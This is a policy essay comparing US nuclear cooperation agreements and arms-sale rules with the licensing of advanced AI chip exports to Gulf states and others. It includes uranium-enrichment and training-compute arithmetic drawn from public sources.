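# Nuclear cooperation agreements and arms sales as models for AI chip deals

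## Background: three ways the United States licenses sensitive exports

The United States exports nuclear reactors, weapons and advanced AI chips under three separate bodies of law. Before an American company can sell a reactor or its fuel abroad, the United States and the buyer's country must have a nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a Section 123 agreement after the part of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that requires it. The Arms Export Control Act (AECA) of 1976 governs weapons exports. AI chip exports fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

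The nuclear and arms regimes are decades old. Even after a sale, both limit how the buyer uses the goods, require American consent before the buyer passes them on, and provide for checks. Congress can also vote to stop a deal. Plans to sell hundreds of thousands of AI chips to foreign states and the companies they control date only from 2025, and the designers, critics and buyers in these deals have all looked to reactors and weapons for precedents. For example, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, a web page that makes the case for trusting the country with American chips, lists the UAE's 2009 Section 123 agreement as part of its record.

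### Chips, weights and uranium

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images. The leading supplier is the American company Nvidia. Compute means the processing capacity of these chips. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, while officials negotiating export deals tend to count it in units of a reference chip, lately Nvidia's GB300.

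An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with the user's input. Training produces the weights. A computer runs text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the words that actually came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. The weights are stored in a large file, and anyone who copies it can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training.

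By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for each word or word fragment in the training data. A model with a trillion weights that learns from 17 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ operations. A chip of the GB300's class performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Thirty-five thousand of them, the number that Washington approved for each of two Gulf companies in November 2025, could train the model in about a month. The same chips could then be used for weather forecasts or military planning without any change to the hardware.

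Uranium is dual-use in a similar way. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Modern enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Removing 860 of the uranium-238 atoms raises that share to 5 per cent, the level used in ordinary reactor fuel. Removing another 132 raises it to nearly 90 per cent, which is bomb material. Most of the work is therefore already done by the time uranium is reactor fuel, and the same centrifuges can enrich it further to make bomb material.

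A reactor opens another path to a bomb, because some of the uranium-238 in its fuel turns into plutonium. Reprocessing separates plutonium and uranium from used fuel, which makes the plutonium available for new fuel or for weapons. This risk explains the interest in what nuclear diplomats call the gold standard, a buyer's binding promise to forgo both enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer from Congress's research service, notes that American law does not require that promise. The UAE's ambassador in Washington has since used the phrase for AI, describing his country's arrangement with the United States as a new "Gold Standard" for securing chips and models (Fortune, 2025).

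### A reactor

A government that wants an American power reactor starts with the State Department, which negotiates the Section 123 agreement. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation*, the Energy Department provides technical help and must concur, and the negotiators consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also licenses domestic reactors. The department's July 2025 list had 26 such agreements in force. The Atomic Energy Act sets nine criteria that determine the main terms the buyer's government signs. They include safeguards, which are accounting and inspections, mainly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to detect diversion of nuclear material.

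The President then sends Congress the agreement and a written determination that it will not pose an unreasonable risk to the common defence and security. The submission also includes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, in which the State Department explains how the agreement meets the legal criteria, and a classified annex that the department prepares in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. An ordinary agreement can take effect after a waiting period unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval, which the President may veto. Kerr and Nikitin explain that if the President has exempted the agreement from any of the nine criteria, Congress must pass a resolution of approval before it can take effect.

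Even with a Section 123 agreement in force, each export needs its own licence or other authorisation. A company that wants to export a reactor applies to the NRC, which must establish, among other things, that IAEA safeguards will cover the exported items, that the recipient will protect them physically, that it will not use them for explosives, and that it will not pass them on without American approval. If the NRC finds that an export falls short, the President can still authorise it on national security or nonproliferation grounds, but must first put the case before Congress. Two other routes do not require a Section 123 agreement. The Energy Secretary can authorise limited forms of nuclear assistance, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use items with nuclear applications.

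### A fighter aircraft

Foreign air forces usually buy American fighters through a Foreign Military Sale, a contract between governments. The buyer's defence ministry sends a letter of request. The State Department decides whether the sale suits American foreign policy, and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, part of the Pentagon, administers it with the US Air Force. If the sale exceeds a value set in the Arms Export Control Act (AECA), the administration notifies Congress of the aircraft, quantity and estimated price before making a formal offer. Congress can then try to block the sale with a joint resolution of disapproval, as it can with a Section 123 agreement.

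If Congress does not block the sale, the two governments sign a Letter of Offer and Acceptance. Under its standard terms, the buyer may use the aircraft only for permitted purposes such as self-defence, may not pass them to another user or country (retransfer) without American consent, and must let American officials check on them. The US government usually buys the aircraft from the manufacturer and hands them over, often years later. Training, spare parts and munitions may come under the same contract or later ones.

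The AECA also allows direct commercial sales, in which the manufacturer negotiates and signs a contract with the foreign buyer, and the US government is not a party. The manufacturer applies for a licence from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which takes advice from the Pentagon. For significant military equipment, the foreign buyer signs a certificate promising not to re-export or resell the goods without permission, and the directorate can require the buyer's government to sign as well. Congress also reviews large commercial sales. A foreign government can therefore make much the same promises through either channel, but it owes them under a contract with the US government only in a Foreign Military Sale.

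### A shipment of AI chips

Chip exports most resemble the commercial channel. Nvidia, a server maker or a cloud company agrees a deal with a customer abroad and, where the EAR require it, applies for a licence to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and applies those rules. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy take part in the review. BIS can then refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

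This route has no counterpart to the Section 123 agreement. No statute requires the buyer's government to sign anything before the chips are exported. The executive branch decides in each case whether to negotiate a political framework alongside the licences, as it has with the UAE, and whether to write security terms into a company's licence. Congress has no formal chance to disapprove. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reported in November that lawmakers were pressing to attach several chip-control bills to the annual defence policy act, but noted that they have little direct power over the licences.

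BIS can also change who needs a licence by issuing a regulation. As written, the EAR require a licence to export the most advanced chips to any destination. But BIS enforces this requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, according to its rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). That rule took effect on 10 July, the day it was released, without the public comment period that most federal regulations need.

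The foreign customer can own the chips, or an American cloud company can own and run them, in the customer's country or elsewhere, and sell access over a network. This choice has no close parallel in reactor sales. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, prefers the cloud model for countries that are not close allies, because the American operator can check who its customers are, keep records of use and cut off access. IFP argues that a direct sale gives up both visibility and control once the hardware crosses the border. This is a fair description of physical control, but it overstates the loss of legal oversight, since a licence can require reporting after delivery.

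### The Gulf chip deals

Before the deals of 2025, Microsoft had already accumulated more than 21,000 Nvidia GPUs in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, Fortune reported. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a Georgetown University study (Chavez, 2025), says that Microsoft operated some of these chips in data centres belonging to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, and that the export approval restricted access and use.

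The deals grew in scale in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a government-to-government framework, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, and a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that will eventually draw 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 builds the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to the official launch notice, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). Under a preliminary understanding that Chavez summarises from press reports, the UAE could import up to 500,000 top-end Nvidia chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies working in the country.

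Saudi Arabia's announcements that month were commercial. Humain, a new AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, agreed to take an initial 18,000 GB300 chips from Nvidia and to build an "AI Zone" with Amazon's cloud business for more than $5 billion. As late as October 2025, Chavez found no public US-Saudi framework comparable to the Emirati one. The two governments signed an AI partnership the following month, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. Humain expanded its plans at the same time to include 150,000 chips in the zone with Amazon and a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Fortune (2025). Its plans now totalled 600,000 Nvidia chips.

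On 19 November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Humain's limit was only about 6 per cent of what it said that day it would purchase. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", the department told Pietsch (2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). BIS was still discussing those requirements with the two companies when it announced the approvals.

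Deliveries were slow. Humain's chief executive announced a first shipment at the end of December 2025, according to Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025). The UAE's ambassador announced his country's "first batch" on 8 May 2026, a year after the framework, but did not say how many chips it included, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). Microsoft already had chips in the UAE, so he presumably meant the first batch under the new arrangement.

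The July 2026 rule then removed most of these licence requirements for the UAE. Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI may now receive advanced chips there without a licence, in any quantity. The permission for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it; they are expected to "become U.S. companies" by then or apply again. Everyone else there, including state-owned corporations, still needs a licence or a place on the approved list. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) connected the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The rule also eased exports of some military goods. Saudi Arabia received no such exemption for chips, and Humain still depends on licences.

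The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has affected construction. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported in September that the Emirati authorities will probably spread the later stages of the campus over several sites, some underground. The first 200 megawatts were still due within the year. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that Humain and Nvidia announced a further 84 megawatts in Saudi Arabia in October, including 50 for an unnamed American customer. Hancock reports that this involves around 27,000 GPUs, with installation starting in the last quarter of 2026.

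These figures also imply that each GPU uses roughly 3 kilowatts, including cooling, if 27,000 of them take up the whole 84 megawatts. At that rate, the 35,000 chips covered by a November 2025 licence would use a little over half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts, and the full 5 gigawatts would support about 1.6 million chips. A chip is small enough to carry by hand, and a customer in a third country can use thousands of them remotely. It is therefore unclear which of the safeguards developed for reactors and fighter aircraft would suit chips.

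## Setting the legal minimum: Section 123 and an AI equivalent

Section 123 dates from 1954, but Congress added its strict nonproliferation conditions in 1978. They apply to less trusted buyers and also to close allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which all have Section 123 agreements. The law sets no such minimum conditions for chip deals.

### The nine criteria

The criteria appear in Section 123a, which is part of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of federal law that contains the Atomic Energy Act. Unless the President grants an exemption, an agreement with a country that has no nuclear weapons must meet all nine:

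1. The buyer guarantees safeguards on everything the United States supplies, and on any plutonium or enriched uranium produced with it, for as long as the buyer controls them. This duty outlasts the agreement, so a government cannot cancel the agreement and then do as it likes with the fuel.
2. The buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those with no American content. Otherwise it could run an inspected American reactor for electricity and an uninspected one of its own for plutonium.
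3. The buyer promises not to use the supplies, or material produced with them, for a nuclear explosive, for research on one, or for any other military purpose. The last phrase also excludes uses that fall short of a bomb, such as fuelling a submarine.
4. The United States may demand its supplies back, along with the material produced with them, if the buyer detonates a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. A country that breaks out of the system is then not entitled to keep what it gained from co-operating.
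5. The buyer may not pass supplies to unauthorised people or to another country without American consent. This stops a trusted buyer from becoming the supplier of an untrusted one.
6. The buyer keeps nuclear material physically secure. Here the danger is theft, by terrorists or by insiders, and the buyer's government may be entirely honest.
7. The buyer obtains American approval before it enriches or reprocesses the material. Without this, it could turn reactor fuel into bomb material under cover of a civilian fuel programme.
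8. The United States approves in advance any site where the buyer stores plutonium, uranium-233 (another bomb material) or uranium enriched above 20 per cent. These are the materials closest to use in a weapon, and the rule prevents stockpiles in places that Washington does not know about or considers badly guarded.
9. If the buyer builds a plant using sensitive American nuclear technology, the plant and its products fall under all the same requirements. A buyer cannot escape the conditions by copying what it received and running the copy.

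The second and fourth criteria do not apply to the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers, which is how China can have a Section 123 agreement.

Section 123's nine criteria do not include the gold standard. The seventh criterion covers only material with an American connection, and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* points out that a buyer can still obtain enrichment technology from another supplier and use it on uranium from elsewhere. The gold standard closes that gap, but American negotiators have to get each buyer to agree to it. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it preferred to decide case by case whether to insist on it.

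### The President's written case

In the Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which is unclassified, the State Department must check the agreement against the nine criteria and judge whether its safeguards and peaceful-use promises are adequate to keep American help out of any military or explosive programme. The second task is harder because an agreement can contain every required clause and still depend on weak inspection.

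Congress's main review period cannot begin until the statement arrives. If either foreign affairs committee asks, the State, Energy and Defense Departments and the NRC must each give their own view of the controls, so an agency overruled within the administration has a lawful way to tell Congress that it disagreed.

Section 123 requires the President to determine that the agreement will promote the common defence and security and will not pose an unreasonable risk to them. It sets no test for either judgement.

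The President can exempt an agreement from any of the criteria by finding that the requirement would be "seriously prejudicial" to American nonproliferation objectives, or would otherwise jeopardise the common defence and security. This wording is broad, but an exempted agreement is harder to bring into force, because Congress must pass a resolution approving it, a rule added in 1985. No agreement now in force went through that procedure, according to Kerr and Nikitin. For India, Congress passed a special law in 2006 that waived some of the requirements.

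The defence policy act for fiscal year 2020 barred the President from submitting an assessment statement for any country that is not implementing an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, including to sites that hold no declared nuclear material. This condition is separate from the nine criteria, but it blocks a Section 123 agreement with such a country because the review cannot start without the statement. Countries that already had a Section 123 agreement in June 2019 are exempt.

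The bar lifts 90 days after the President sends four congressional committees a report on how the agreement would serve American security without contributing to proliferation. Because Congress does not have to approve the report, this condition is much weaker than the nine criteria. The Trump administration has already used the waiver for Saudi Arabia.

### The Diffusion Rule and the 2026 draft

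The Biden administration came closest to a general system for chips. A week before leaving office in January 2025, it issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country and controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes three groups of countries under the rule. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under a US arms embargo remained cut off. Most of the world, including the Gulf states, fell in between.

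Agreements between governments affected how many chips this middle group could import. The White House said at the time that ordinary buyers in each country could together import about 50,000 advanced GPUs, not counting purchases by specially vetted companies. A government could double that cap by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean energy policies with those of the United States. A country that signed nothing could still have bought chips, though fewer, whereas a country without a Section 123 agreement could not buy an American reactor.

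BIS announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested against it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

In March 2026 the press obtained a draft of a possible replacement. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) summarises the Reuters and Bloomberg reports on it. The strictest tier applied when a single company would own more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one country, and it required the host government to take part in the approval. Bloomberg reported that the United States would allow such exports only to allies that both made strict security commitments and invested in American AI infrastructure,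 at a ratio the draft left open. Reuters described the investment and the security assurances as alternatives.

Reuters reported that even orders of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence, while Bloomberg described a simplified review for orders up to that size. Both also mentioned exemptions, so small orders most likely needed a licence by default but could be exempted. For an exemption, the chipmaker would have to monitor the chips after export, and the buyer would have to run software that prevented anyone from linking them into a large cluster. Companies seeking up to 100,000 chips might need assurances between governments, and installations approaching 200,000 could face visits from American export-control officials.

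By this scale, the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for each of G42 and Humain in November 2025 would have fallen in the range where governments give assurances. Humain's plans for 600,000 chips would have put it far into the top tier. G42 would have reached 200,000 chips after two years if it received a fifth of the 500,000 a year set out in the preliminary UAE understanding. But the Commerce Department withdrew the draft, and none of these thresholds became law.

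### The rules in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, removed most of the Diffusion Rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to three existing country groups, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East. They also need one for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. American-headquartered companies in those five countries can receive chips without a licence if the exporter reports the sale. Anywhere in the world, exporters also need a licence for chips for data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Sales to a British or German buyer without such customers will usually need no licence.

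The rule does put some pressure on governments. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. But it doesn't ask them to commit to anything in advance, and no agreed text defines what counts as tolerating evasion.

Four days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal with the government of Qatar in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Under the deal, the department will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Qatar's national AI company, QAI, may receive 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The terms cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and BIS is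 to monitor compliance.

This resembles a small Section 123 agreement, since a government has negotiated terms with Washington before the exports begin. But no law specified which terms the department had to obtain. The table compares the nine criteria with the chip rules and the published outline of the Qatar deal.

| Section 123a criterion | Nearest requirement for chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|
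| 1. Safeguards for as long as the buyer holds the supplies | The EAR still apply to chips after delivery. BIS monitors the Qatar deal, and no international body inspects. |
| 2. Safeguards on all the country's peaceful nuclear activity | None. A licence does not cover the buyer's other chips. |
| 3. No explosive or other military use | No general ban. The EAR restrict military users in certain countries, including China. |
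| 4. American right to demand return | None in the general rules. BIS can stop further exports and blacklist a company. |
| 5. Consent before retransfer | A new licence for re-export, or for transfer within a country, where the destination, user or use requires one. |
| 6. Physical security | A term of the Qatar deal, but no general requirement for every export. |
| 7. Consent before enrichment or reprocessing | No general consent for training powerful models. A data centre needs a licence to supply large amounts of compute to companies from arms-embargoed countries. |
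| 8. Approved storage for weapons-usable material | None for model weights, since BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's control on them. |
| 9. Same terms for plants built with American technology | The EAR cover many advanced chips made abroad with American technology, but not the models that customers train on them. |

The two systems are most alike on resale. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule covers a change of use after delivery, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. The chip rules are also well developed on foreign manufacture, because the United States already claims authority over chips made abroad with its technology.

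The second criterion has no counterpart. It opens a country's whole civilian nuclear programme to inspection, so that American supplies cannot free up other material for a bomb. A state could make the same substitution with compute by running its commercial work on licensed American chips and using unlicensed ones for a military model, without breaking any condition on the American chips.

### Proposals for a chip agreement

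Some writers would start with an international agreement. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered the benefits of civilian nuclear technology along with measures to control its dangers. Under this plan, the United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with other countries, and use their position in the chip supply chain to stop outsiders from undercutting the arrangement.

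*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter trade, a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a country could import advanced chips only if a new international agency had certified its regulation of the most powerful AI. This comes closest to the second criterion, because supply would depend on how a country governs all its advanced AI, including systems built and run without imported chips. It also demands much more than any current deal. The United States itself would need a national system of AI regulation to be certified.

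Both plans need many governments to agree. A narrower option is for Congress to copy the structure of Section 123 into American export law. The law would set a short list of mandatory terms, require a public assessment and a written presidential determination, and allow an exemption only after a vote.

### Statute or case-by-case licensing

The past two years are probably the best argument for a statute. The executive branch issued a worldwide licensing system, suspended it within four months and abandoned a draft replacement. It then added five countries to the licence list in a single rule. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS used the 2018 export control law to impose that rule without prior notice and comment. A statute would be harder to reverse. This would also help buyers, who need years to build a large data centre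 and cannot know whether the next administration will honour the current terms.

A statute would also limit what Washington can accept in exchange for weaker security. None of Section 123's nine criteria concerns money. By contrast, the 2026 draft would have made investment in American data centres part of the bargain. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and other companies could sell high-end chips to China in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, condemned this as a "pay-to-play scheme". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did attach conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), including a cap on volume and screening of remote customers. But BIS wrote those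 conditions after the President had announced the sales, and it can remove them the same way it added them. Under a statute, an administration could still ask for investment, but it could not accept the money in place of a required safeguard.

Chips change much faster than reactors, and defenders of case-by-case licensing can cite this against a legal minimum. The 1978 criteria have lasted because plutonium is as dangerous now as it was then. Had Congress written a chip threshold into law in 2022, it would already need revision. This is a good reason to keep performance figures out of a statute, but not to reject all legal criteria. Terms such as consent before resale and secure storage do not depend on a chip's speed, and Congress could let BIS decide which chips they cover.

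Delay is a more serious objection. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group that wants more nuclear cooperation agreements, warns in *Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* that American companies lose access to foreign markets where no agreement exists. The United States and Saudi Arabia began talks on a Section 123 agreement in 2012. If Congress required an agreement before any advanced chip could be exported, companies could lose access to dozens of markets at once during negotiations, and chips become outdated within a few years.

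Licensing also lets negotiators fit the terms to the buyer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends continued partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtakes the United States in compute. That concern hardly arises with a small European buyer, and a uniform list of terms could be too weak for the Gulf or needlessly strict elsewhere. The Energy Department and the nuclear industry make a similar argument for deciding case by case on enrichment and reprocessing. In the nuclear system, though, negotiators vary the terms beyond the nine criteria, which are the legal minimum. That minimum did not prevent the UAE from accepting stricter terms.

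The case for a statute is therefore strongest for very large deals. Section 123 already allows a shorter review for agreements that cover only reactors of up to 5 thermal megawatts. A chip law could likewise apply only above a threshold, such as the draft's 200,000 chips. Few buyers would reach it, and their governments are already negotiating with Washington, so the added delay would be modest. The largest burden would fall on the executive branch, which would have to explain its terms in public and could no longer drop one of them without asking Congress.

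Even so, Congress could not legislate everything that makes Section 123 work. Section 123's first, second and fourth criteria rely on IAEA safeguards, which inspectors carry out in countries that have agreed to admit them. Compute has no equivalent of the IAEA. Until it does, an American chip statute could require buyers to accept inspections, but BIS or the exporting companies would have to conduct them.

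## Choosing what to restrict: the AI counterpart of uranium enrichment

A buyer that accepts the gold standard gives up enrichment and reprocessing but can do almost anything else with a civilian reactor. American negotiators who wanted a similar promise in a chip deal would first have to decide which activity the buyer should give up. Writers on AI governance have proposed several answers, though some think no good answer exists.

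### How much work lies between fuel and a bomb

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. If F kilograms of feed at concentration f yield P kilograms of product at concentration p and T kilograms of tails at concentration t, the work is:

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

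The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so F = P(p − t)/(f − t) and T = F − P.

The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, assumes that natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235 and the tails 0.3 per cent. Making one kilogram of reactor fuel at 5 per cent then takes 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 10.75 kilograms of tails. V is 2.650 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.885 for the feed, so the separative work is 2.650 + 10.75 × 5.771 − 11.75 × 4.885, or about 7.29 SWU.

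A kilogram at 93 per cent, which weapon designers prefer, takes 202 SWU from natural uranium. But a government that already has reactor fuel needs 19.7 kilograms of it and only 58 more SWU. Making that fuel took 19.7 × 7.29, or about 144 SWU, which is 71 per cent of the total. The same formula gives the figures for other levels:

| Uranium-235 level | Kilograms needed to make 1 kg at 93% | SWU already spent | Share of the total work |
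|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25.1 | 134 | 66% |
| 5% | 19.7 | 144 | 71% |
| 20% | 4.7 | 182 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.6 | 196 | 97% |
| 93% | 1.0 | 202 | 100% |

The early stages of enrichment take the most work because the plant processes much more material then. Each kilogram of bomb uranium starts as 232 kilograms of natural uranium, but fewer than 20 kilograms are left to process once the uranium reaches 5 per cent enrichment. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) gives nearly the same figures for the share of the work completed at 5 and 20 per cent.

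A government could enrich uranium faster by wasting fuel. If it left 2 per cent uranium-235 in the tails, going from 5 to 93 per cent would take about 31 SWU instead of 58, but 30 kilograms of fuel instead of 20.

A large power reactor needs about 20,000 kilograms of fuel a year, which about 2,900 modern centrifuges can enrich. By Holdren's figures, the same centrifuges could produce enough material each year for about 15 bombs of the simplest design, or 30 of a more efficient one. If the centrifuges started with finished reactor fuel, they could in theory enrich enough for one efficient bomb in less than four days, plus the time it takes to reconnect them. A country that makes its own reactor fuel is therefore always close to having bomb material, even if it has kept all its promises.

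### Four tests for a sensitive activity

Enrichment is a good activity to restrict partly because it is a bottleneck. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Gambrell (2026), in *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*, notes that a country must also master other steps, such as synchronising high explosives, but these are no use without that material.

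Enrichment can also be separated from civil nuclear power. A power station runs just as well on imported fuel, so a ban on domestic enrichment does not affect the station or the people who use its electricity.

Another test is whether outsiders can observe the activity, and enrichment meets it less well. A government can hide centrifuges in small or underground sites much more easily than it can hide a reactor (Arms Control Association, 2026). The centrifuges needed to fuel a large reactor draw only about 2 megawatts. A complete ban is easier to inspect than a cap, because any centrifuge inspectors find is a violation. Under a cap, they would also have to measure what it produced.

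Finally, the buyer does not need enrichment as long as someone will sell it fuel. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and takes it back after use, and the UAE gave up enrichment.

A limit on the size of enrichment plants would not work nearly as well as a ban, because any plant big enough to be useful for generating electricity is more than big enough for weapons. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran could perform an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. That was too little to fuel its Bushehr power reactor, which needs about 150,000, but in theory enough for at least six simple bombs a year.

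The table applies the four tests to enrichment and to six AI candidates. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

| Activity | Bottleneck? | Separable from civil use? | Observable? | Can the buyer do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Making advanced chips | Yes, for now | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training frontier models | Yes, but less than before | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |
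| Holding frontier model weights | Until similar weights are public | Mostly | No | Yes, with remote access |
| Fine-tuning | No | No | Hardly | With difficulty |
| Running models at scale | Increasingly | No | The building, but not the work | No |
| Automated AI research | Probably | Partly | Hardly | Mostly |

### Making chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2024)* compares the route from uranium ore to enriched uranium with the route from raw materials to chips and then to a trained model. Both depend on an input that is hard to produce and that governments can count, but chip production is more concentrated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), made up of exporting states that agree non-binding guidelines for nuclear sales, keeps a list of dual-use goods. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips have only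 one.

Chip making does well on all four tests, but a promise to forgo it would achieve little in a deal like those in the Gulf, where the buyers want finished chips. A country with enough of them can train models without a chip factory.

A footnote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* offers a more exact comparison, in which chips are like centrifuges, data is like the uranium they process, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. This comparison makes a large chip deal look much more unusual. Selling reactor fuel under safeguards is ordinary nuclear trade, but the United States has never directly transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

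The centrifuge comparison seems better, because running a model doesn't use up the chip. The concentration of chip making still matters, because it lets the United States and its allies set terms for buyers. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in *AI Frontiers*, calls this dominance temporary and points to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. If that is right, the United States has limited time to obtain promises from buyers about how they will use their chips.

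### Training: what 35,000 chips can do

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members could not use advanced chips for excessively risky training runs. According to the paper, governments have settled on 10²⁶ operations as a common threshold for extra scrutiny, and only five to ten companies will probably need monitoring.

A size threshold suits AI training better than uranium enrichment. A frontier training run needs far more compute than most civil users ever buy, so a threshold could restrict it while leaving hospitals, universities and ordinary companies alone. Enrichment lacks this advantage because a bomb programme needs less enrichment capacity than a civil one.

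The November 2025 licences for 35,000 chips of the GB300's class show what such a threshold would mean in practice. The European Union's guidelines for its AI Act give a method for calculating training compute from the hardware, and *Thomson (2026)*, a technical report on a family of language models, follows it. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed, and utilisation (the average share of that peak speed the chips achieve).

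Assume a peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, using 8-bit numbers, and utilisation of 20 per cent. The time for a run of 10²⁶ operations is then:

10²⁶ / (35,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.2) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days

A run of 10²⁷ operations would take ten times as long, about 11 months. At 35 per cent utilisation, the two runs would take 19 days and about 6 months.

The research group Epoch AI lists the training of xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 35,000 chips would need five and a half months to match it. Epoch estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After another year of such growth, a frontier run would take these chips more than two years. The 600,000 chips Humain plans to acquire could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in under three weeks. A single 35,000-chip licence is therefore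 too small to keep a buyer at the frontier of training, but Humain's full planned purchase would be large enough.

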